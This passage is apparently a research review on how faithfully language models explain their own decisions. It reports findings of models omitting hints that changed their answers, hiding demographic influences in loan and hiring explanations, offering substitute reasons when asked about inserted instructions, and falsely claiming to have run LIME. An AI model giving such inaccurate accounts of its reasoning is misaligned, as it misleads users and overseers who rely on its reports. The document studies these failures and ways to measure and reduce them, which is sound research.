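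The paper covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each question came with a second one, which for most of the datasets was a real record that differed in at most two fields. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

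Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized gain of 34.7%. Across the 18 models, explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 points, for normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, gains showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalized gain, at 36.5%, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.5 had 28.4%.

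Each explanation contained a written assessment followed by a list of the most important factors, so the gain can't be credited to the list alone. The paper doesn't test the list by itself.

Part of the gain also came from fewer false predictions of change. When the second answer was the same as the first, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, depending on the observer, and in 12% to 20% with them. The explanations apparently made observers more likely to treat a small difference as unimportant. This is useful, but a rule that always predicted no change would never make this mistake, and its overall accuracy would be a good baseline. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12.

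The normalized gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

The paper calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car had to kill either four men by going straight or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so it chose to kill the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation.

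These rates don't measure how often an explanation caused the mistake. A case can count even if every observer was wrong before reading the explanation, so some cases may have been hard to predict. The models' inconsistency also accounts for some errors. Even an observer that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with its explanations.

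More reasoning helped less here than in the other two papers. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more useful and didn't clearly change how useful GPT-5.2's were. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user were more useful than the models' chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease or employees. To test this, the researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. These are the normalized gains for the three largest or most capable models in each family:

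| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One case shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her tenure of less than three years, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay and junior job, given her age and degree. In the second record, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' second answers correctly when they read the right model's explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the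 explanations.

The paper treats the advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is consistent, but borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the observers learned was not specific to the model. The rest doesn't have to come from introspection. For example, Sonnet may associate low pay with quitting more strongly than GPT-5.2 does. That association would affect both its prediction and any explanation it wrote, even if Sonnet had no access to how it made the prediction.

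Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. They trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a particular model's behavior. Another model trained on the same data did just as well as the model predicting itself. They note that other researchers found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task, and they aren't sure why the results differ.

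They also asked untrained models directly whether one feature had mattered. Users described a personal conflict, gave their own opinion about who was in the wrong, and asked the model to judge. For each model, the researchers collected 150 cases in which the user's opinion had made the model's verdict much more likely and 150 in which it had made little difference. They then asked the model whether its answer would change without the opinion. Qwen3-8B said yes in practically every case and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B said no in practically every case, so neither model's answers distinguished the two groups. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, identified 67% of the cases in which the opinion had swayed Qwen3-8B and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. A model can therefore fail completely at a question about its own answer that an outsider can partly solve by reading. This doesn't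 show that outsiders have an advantage in general, because Opus is far more capable than Qwen3-8B.

The findings of the three main papers are easiest to reconcile if models have a good idea of what usually affects decisions like theirs, but only a limited ability to tell what affected a particular one. General knowledge would be enough to match the average importance of client fields, avoid naming label borders, and help an observer with similar patients. It would fail more often when the deciding feature was unusual, such as the user's preference in a choice of advisor or the victims' gender in a dilemma. The improvement with reasoning in two of the papers is also compatible with this, since a model that thinks longer can work through the particular case instead of relying on what is generally important.

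Pawar and colleagues already have most of the data for a more direct test. They had the models name features for the same clients and measured how much each feature affected each model's recommendation. For clients who got the same recommendation from Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, one could check whether Sonnet 5's list matches the features' measured effects on Sonnet 5 better than GPT-5.4's list does. If it doesn't, asking Sonnet 5 about its own decision reveals no more than asking another model to guess.

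## When do verbalized attributions mislead?

A list of features can omit one that influenced the answer more than those listed, change order when the prompt changes, or lose information when someone rewrites it as fluent prose. These failures mostly mean that the reader learns less than expected. Other failures are worse because they give the reader a false account of a decision and no reason to doubt it.

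### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Suppose a model answers C to a hard science question and gives three sensible reasons. The prompt also contains a note that a professor favored C, and without the note the model answers B. A person who reads only the explanation will think the three reasons led the model to choose C.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added cues to models' prompts. They attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers formed a pattern. They found that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

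Chen and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with two reasoning models, which write especially long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the model's answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

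Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1. Rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and answers the user had suggested (53.9%).

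These rates describe the chain of thought, which many products hide from the user. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. But the search also counts cases where a model mentions a hint and rejects it, and a final answer leaves out most of the thinking anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

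Small differences between such rates mean little. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. Young reports that the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For answers suggested by the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The gap between 40% and 90% is probably too large for the choice of classifier to explain.

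One can detect a hidden hint by running the prompt several times with and without it, but this works only for someone who already suspects the hint.

### Asking the model directly

In most hint experiments, researchers don't ask the model what influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They had models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking telling it to avoid Einstein, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). Afterwards they asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

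These are the averages over 50 such lists:

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Reason acknowledged, extreme | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason acknowledged, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

When the models didn't acknowledge the inserted reason, they usually gave another, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention.

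The acknowledgment rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues count 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of runs with an inserted sentence, but in some of those runs the model listed the item anyway, so there was nothing to acknowledge. Excluding those runs raises DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons to about 63% (35.3/56.4), though its rate for extreme reasons is still only 7%.

In a case study, the researchers put the same kind of instruction in the user's prompt, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. So models can sometimes report this kind of cause, depending partly on where it appears. Keeping the thinking text is useful because readers can find the inserted sentence there.

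### Demographic cues

Many influences on a model's answer are part of the ordinary input. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the ratio. Neither explanation cited religion, and each looks reasonable on its own.

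To find such cases, Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model read 30 inputs and suggest concepts that might matter. The model then writes two versions of each input, one with more of the concept and one with less. The researchers flag a concept if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and explanations cite it in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ.

Tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions showed effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every flagged gender effect favored women, and every flagged racial or ethnic effect favored minorities. Some other effects would have been hard to guess. QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers for a software job whose description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models favored loan applications with a formal tone.

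Effects of this size are weak evidence about any single decision. Claude approved 3.7 percentage points more applications when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net difference of about 93 out of 2,500. The reported p-value implies that the two decisions differed for roughly 350 applicants, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, a similar number of the 220 probably were too, and religion would have decided only about 93 of the 350 cases, or 27%. Explanations cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, which is still too low but much closer to 27% than to 100%.

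The method can also miss the most misleading explanations, because it counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographics, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." If the applicant's background did change the decision, this statement would be false, but the method could still count the concept as disclosed.

When the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased, their method detected 34 of 40 biases. It can't detect a bias that the concept-writing model doesn't propose.

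### Reasons that are cited but don't matter

An explanation can also cite a feature that had almost no effect. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, check for this as well as for omissions. They measure how far a model's answers shift when a concept changes, and how often its explanations present the concept as an influence. For one changed version of the question, the shift is

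Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y)/P(y)]

where P(y) and P′(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change. They average this over the changed versions.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it picked the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. These frequencies give a shift of 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

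Another question describes two men helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is incompetent. "Undetermined" is one of the options. Each cell gives the measured effect and then the share of explanations that cited the concept:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
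| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |

All three models almost always chose "Undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the models cautious about questions that mention social identity. Caution may be the right response here, but the explanation gives the wrong reason for it.

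In a more worrying medical example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose long-term treatment for a young woman with signs of anorexia. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on its choice (0.32), but its explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10). A doctor who used these explanations to check the recommendation would have focused on facts that had less influence on it.

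Matton and colleagues summarize faithfulness as the correlation between effects and mentions. On the social questions, it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. With only 30 questions, the margins of error overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the oldest model was the most faithful. Scores for single questions are even weaker evidence. Claude got 0.45 on the bake sale question, even though its three effects are equal to two decimal places and an ordinary correlation with them would be undefined. The statistical model pools information across questions, and most of the 0.45 probably comes from the other questions.

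### Invented procedures

A score of 0.7 next to a feature looks like a measurement. Teofili and colleagues tried to find out where such scores come from. They had each model match records and score their features, then asked it for the exact procedure behind the scores. They collected 20 replies per model, ten about fictional books and ten about fictional car parts. The experiment is in their preprint but not in the journal version.

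ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME. It gave the formula for weighting the altered records and described its scores as regression coefficients. But LIME requires running the model again on those altered records, and ChatGPT-5 had only written a reply. In several cases it wrote that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb.

Claude 4.6 Sonnet described a rule of thumb every time and made clear that it hadn't run the full LIME procedure. The rule it described gave positive scores to fields where the two records differed and negative scores to fields where they agreed, with larger scores for fields that usually distinguish one item from another. Llama 3.1 8B gave different accounts for different records, including the similarity of word embeddings, the number of shared words and a default score of zero for everything.

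Teofili and colleagues conclude that the lack of a real procedure is a root cause of unreliable self-reports. This is plausible, but a model can give a false account of how it scored the features and still score them well. In the deletion tests, ChatGPT-5's lists did about as well as Claude's, although Claude's accounts were more honest.

Claude's account could also be wrong, but it is easy to test by checking whether the fields that agree have negative scores. A claim to have run LIME is even easier to check, because the log should contain hundreds or thousands of extra model runs. If it contains only the conversation, the claim is false.

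### Reports that get worse when the answer is wrong

People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake. Teofili and colleagues found that Claude's feature lists were less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones. They measured faithfulness by the area under the deletion curve, where a larger area is worse. Claude's area was 0.471 larger for wrong answers with the zero-shot prompt and 0.480 larger with the step-by-step prompt. Worked examples reduced the gap to 0.090. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the gap never exceeded 0.05.

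Teofili and colleagues consider two possible interpretations of this. Claude may make up reasons after a wrong answer, or hard pairs of records may cause both bad answers and bad explanations.

A third possibility is that the test works badly for wrong answers. Suppose a model wrongly answers that two listings describe different cameras, and the field it names did cause the error. Deleting that field makes the answer correct. If F1 is measured against the correct answers, as is usual, it goes up. The area then grows and the list looks less faithful, even though it included the field that caused the mistake. This probably isn't the full explanation, because CERTA showed almost no gap between right and wrong answers on the same test. The decision flip rate would be a safer measure, since it doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right.

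The gap is also based on few mistakes in some datasets. All three models had a perfect F1 on the restaurant records, so there were no wrong answers to explain.

### Scores that conflict with the model's own edits

Teofili and colleagues used the same prompts to ask each model for a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that would reverse its answer. One would expect the edit to change the highest-scoring features. They measured this in two ways. Alignment is the changed features' share of the total score. Top-k overlap is the share of changed features that are among the k highest-scoring.

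For whole fields, average alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.78, depending on the model and prompt, and overlap from 0.01 to 0.45. For single words, alignment was at most 0.25 and overlap at most 0.05. The two kinds of explanation would often point a reader to different parts of the records.

It isn't clear which model was the most consistent, because the paper's text and chart disagree. The text ranks Claude above ChatGPT-5, but the chart shows an alignment for fields of 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5 and only 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude. The text also says worked examples helped Claude and hurt ChatGPT-5, while the chart shows the opposite. A swap of the two names in either the text or the chart would explain both discrepancies, which appear in the preprint and the journal version.

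Some disagreement between the scores and an edit is harmless. In the paper's example with the two Nikons, the fields have scores of 0.7 for "Nikon D750", 0.6 for "Nikon D850", and 0.2 and 0.01 for the sensors. Changing "D850" to "D750" is a sensible way to make the records match, but its alignment is only 0.6/1.51, or 0.40, because it changes only one of the two model names. An edit that changed every field would have an alignment of 1 without showing which fields mattered.

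CERTA's results are also a reason for caution, because its scores and edits did extremely well when tested separately, but their field alignment was only 0.45 to 0.50. Overlap distinguishes the methods better, since CERTA's field overlap was 0.53 to 0.76.

### Counterfactuals that fail or change too much

A model's edit may not even reverse its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small artificial datasets. In one, a model had to use a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to decide whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers had the model judge all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

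When simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far too large to explain much about the original answer. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to raise a house above the threshold, it proposed the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

The researchers measured the size of a change with Gower's distance, which for numerical features is the average of each feature's change divided by its range. Changing a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor into the largest house gives a distance of (0.84 + 0.50 + 0.67 + 1)/4, or 0.75. If adding 2,000 square feet (an invented figure) would have been enough, the necessary distance was only 0.05.

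When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models made the opposite mistake and proposed changes that were too small. On a similar task about income, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets and models, only 14.9% of the proposed changes were the smallest possible. A person who followed such advice, say by lowering their blood pressure by the stated amount, would often get the same prediction as before.

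Kalyvas and colleagues found high flip rates for large models, but a high flip rate doesn't show that a model can locate the threshold at which its answer changes. A user can check an edit by running it in a new conversation, then undoing part of it and running it again. If half the change also reverses the answer, the explanation overstated how much had to change.

### Are the models unable to tell, or have they learned to give good reasons?

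*Lack of access* is the most natural explanation for the results on counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own behavior in another conversation. The failures weren't due to poor arithmetic, since o3 compared distances perfectly, or to unstable answers, since 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes that Llama 3.3 70B proposed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if it were explaining some other model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

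Lack of access explains the hint results less well. The hint is in the prompt, and the thinking text often mentions it. The model may still lack access to the hint's effect on its answer, but then how often it acknowledges that effect shouldn't depend much on how the hint looks. But Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

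Models may instead have learned to justify answers the way people do. Few people write that they rejected a candidate because of her name, so a model trained on human text would rarely write it either. This would explain why the GPT models in Matton and colleagues' experiment kept citing people's actions and omitting their identities, regardless of the measured effects. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-235B in Hao and colleagues' experiment. The extreme and plausible reasons inserted by the researchers were about equally effective at removing the item from the model's list, but it acknowledged the plausible ones 70.9% of the time and the extreme ones 17.9%. Some of this difference could be guesswork. A model asked why it left out Coca-Cola might mention sugar without drawing on the inserted reason, but it would be unlikely to guess an extreme reason, such as hating humans.

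Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that some of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from the tests. An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything that happened inside the model. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, but many of the same chains passed other tests. For example, replacing the chain with three dots sometimes changed the answer, so the model had evidently used the chain in those cases.

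They also generated many explanations for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and a professor's suggestion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once almost 90% of the time. An independent 13% chance per explanation would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%. At that rate, a user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint seven times out of eight. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more attempts hardly helped.

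Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false. Their argument is weaker for self-reported attributions, when someone has asked the model which features drove its answer. If the professor's note changed the answer from B to C, a list that omits the note doesn't answer what was asked, even if every feature on the list had some influence.

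## Can the reports be made more accurate?

Better prompts have improved accuracy only unevenly, so researchers have also tried two kinds of training, mostly on small open models. One teaches models to predict what influenced their answers, which might help if they can't already tell. The other rewards models for giving their real reasons, which might help if they can tell but have learned to give respectable reasons instead. Other researchers accept that self-reports are unreliable and use them only to decide which features to test.

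### Training a model to name the most influential word

Nobody has a collection of true explanations to train on, so Doi and colleagues made approximate ones by occlusion. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, which are based on Llama 2. They built each training example in three steps:

1. The model classifies a text, such as "I hate waking up early", as negative.
2. Occlusion, with each word redacted instead of deleted, picks the most influential word, perhaps "hate".
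3. The researchers write a short conversation in which the model gives its own answer and then names that word. They train the model only on the last reply.

For each task, the models learned from about 50,000 of these conversations, plus 10,000 examples from their original training to keep them from forgetting other skills. The researchers then used about 5,000 new texts to test whether redacting the word a model named changed its answer. These are the shares of explanations that passed:

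| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of a news item | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

The results for tweets are better than they look, because even the words that occlusion picked passed only 34.2% of the time with the smaller model and 30.4% with the larger one. Extra training on the classification task doesn't explain the gain. When Doi and colleagues trained the 7B model on correct classifications instead, its score on tweets barely changed (12.6%), and its scores on the other two tasks fell.

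The 7B model's explanations of news got worse after it learned to name words. Both models also became much less accurate at classifying news, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from the training. In their figures, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2%, and the 13B model's from 81.5% to 59.7%. The trained models classify news so differently that the word that mattered most to the original model may no longer matter most to them. This can't be the whole reason the 7B model's explanations got worse, since the 13B model's improved despite a similar loss of accuracy.

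Training might also make the classifier less stable, so that it changes its answer more often whichever word is redacted. That would raise the score without making the explanations better. Redacting a random word before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this instability.

Some of what the models learned carried over to other requests. When they could name any number of words, the share of their tweet lists that passed rose after training from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. The trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length. Training on tweets improved the 13B model's explanations by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. It also helped when the model had to redact a tweet itself or edit it to reverse the answer. The model named words like "hate" for tweets and "Iraq"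 for news, so it hadn't simply memorized emotional words.

The training target and the test both measure importance by removing words, so both give little weight to words that make each other redundant, such as "warm" and "funny" in the invented film review. A trained model could therefore learn to overlook redundant evidence and still score well. The edited tweets are a slightly more independent check, because an edit can replace a word instead of removing it. A comparison with gradient scores would be more informative.

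### Would the answer change without the hint?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions and recorded a target model's answers with and without them. They trained a second model, the explainer, to read the question and the hint and predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the target would answer without it. Removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases.

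The explainer was either a trained copy of the target or a different model with the same training. The target itself stayed as it was. The second column of figures is an F1 score, averaged over changed and unchanged answers:

| Target | Explainer | Both predictions correct | Whether the answer changes | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Copy of Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
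| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |

Training improves Qwen's predictions on this task. Without it, Qwen got both predictions right only 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in 8.6% of cases.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a model can explain itself better than another model can, because it has privileged access to its own workings. Each target's copy did better than the other model, even though Llama was generally the weaker explainer. But a copy can get this advantage without any information about the hint's influence. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, the copy can answer the question itself. A copy of Qwen will tend to make the same mistakes as Qwen, while Llama has to learn those mistakes from examples.

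Predicting whether the answer changes is closer to what an attribution requires, and the copies' advantage is smaller there, falling from 25 points to 16.5 for Qwen and from 7 to 3 for Llama. Information about the target's mistakes still helps, since a hint of "B" can't change the answer of a model that would have picked B anyway.

A copy may also have an advantage only because it resembles the target. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting similar models but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The paper still argues that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but not that these experiments show models are aware of their own processing.

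Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account. They trained models to describe which inputs set off particular patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, so a close relative did as well as the model itself. Repeating the hint experiment with a close relative of Qwen would show whether the same is true there.

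Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. A copy's knowledge of the target's exam answers might also explain this result, because their questions were about edits to real prompts, where that knowledge doesn't help.

Someone who only wants accurate predictions will care more that the training carries over to new situations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and a much larger Qwen model on yes-or-no questions about their own behavior. Both then did much better on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. They also improved on conversations written by an automated testing tool, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without any special training.

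Other methods have generalized less well. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed input. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

### Models with known preferences

A model can often describe its decisions correctly by guessing what usually matters. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues ruled out such guessing by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. For each character, they assigned random weights from −100 to 100 to five attributes of the options, such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

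The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then had them make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights they were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the estimated ones:

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
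|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. The researchers trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The models couldn't have memorized the test answers from those examples, but they may have learned to use the −100 to 100 scale more consistently as well as to report more accurately.

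The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to ordinary use but gives weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights came from the models' own ideas about what each character would want. Common sense could again help the models report these weights accurately, and comparing their reports with another model's would help test this.

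Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, but the reports could be useful anyway. The reports describe how a model weighs attributes in general. Multiplying each weight by the difference between two options on that attribute gives an attribution for a particular choice, as in Freedman and Toni's formula.

### Knowing about an influence and mentioning it

A model that can answer "Would your answer change without this word?" may still leave the word out of its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for each skill separately. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan did so to be helpful. When the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan did so to take credit.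 A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly".

In the first kind of training, the models learned to say whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between their replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these models had to explain an answer, they often failed to mention the word that had changed it.

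The second kind of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and a program rewards the good ones. An explanation earned 1 point if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer or left out a word that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation (the phi-CCT metric) reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues also tested answers suggested by the user, but the paper's text gives identical figures for both kinds, probably by mistake.

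These results suggest that detecting an influence and disclosing it are partly separate skills. They fit the idea that models leave out some influences because of how they learned to explain their answers, rather than because they can't detect them.

The scores would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Cheah and colleagues built their datasets so that half of the insertions changed the answer, while in one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets only 1.4% did. Suppose a model mentions 77% of the inserted words that changed the answer and 23% of those that didn't. Its phi-CCT is 0.54 on a balanced dataset. If only 1.4% of insertions change the answer, its phi-CCT falls to 0.15, and only about one in 22 of the inserted words it mentions changed the answer.

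The researchers also identified the influential words once, before training began, and didn't update them as the models changed. As with Doi and colleagues' news classifiers, the explanations may partly describe decisions that the trained model would no longer make. The training carried over to new datasets, but hardly to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached 0.18 on suggested answers, and Qwen showed no such effect.

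Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results when they trained models to write open-ended explanations. In tests with planted hints, the larger Qwen model correctly judged whether to attribute its answer to the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the 8B model didn't improve. On other behaviors, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict what the models would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently made specific claims that were often wrong.

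One can also make a report accurate by changing the behavior it describes. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) does this for general rules, such as which requests a model refuses. Training the model's descriptions to fit its behavior helped another model that read them predict its refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Training the behavior to fit the descriptions instead reduced the model's failure rate on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5% of requests. Something similar might work for attributions. If a model says that an applicant's religion doesn't affect its loan decisions, it would be better to make that true than to have it report the bias accurately.

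### Using self-reports to narrow a search

Computed attributions did better than self-reports in Teofili and colleagues' record-matching tests, but they took far more model runs. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses self-reports to choose which features to test:

1. Ask the model for feature scores with three prompts: zero-shot, step-by-step and with worked examples.
2. Take the top k features from each reply. For fields, k is half of all the fields; for words, it is 5.
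3. Count how often each feature appears in the three lists and keep the k most frequent.
4. If the scores of these features add up to less than 0.5, increase k until they reach 0.5 or every feature is included.
5. Run CERTA or LEMON, but let it change only the selected features.

The example with the two Nikons has four fields, so k is 2. Suppose, with invented replies, that two prompts yield both model names as the top fields and the third yields B-model and A-sensor. B-model appears three times, A-model twice and A-sensor once, so Ellmer tests only the two model names. The final scores come from CERTA or LEMON, so errors in the language model's own scores matter little as long as its lists included the important fields.

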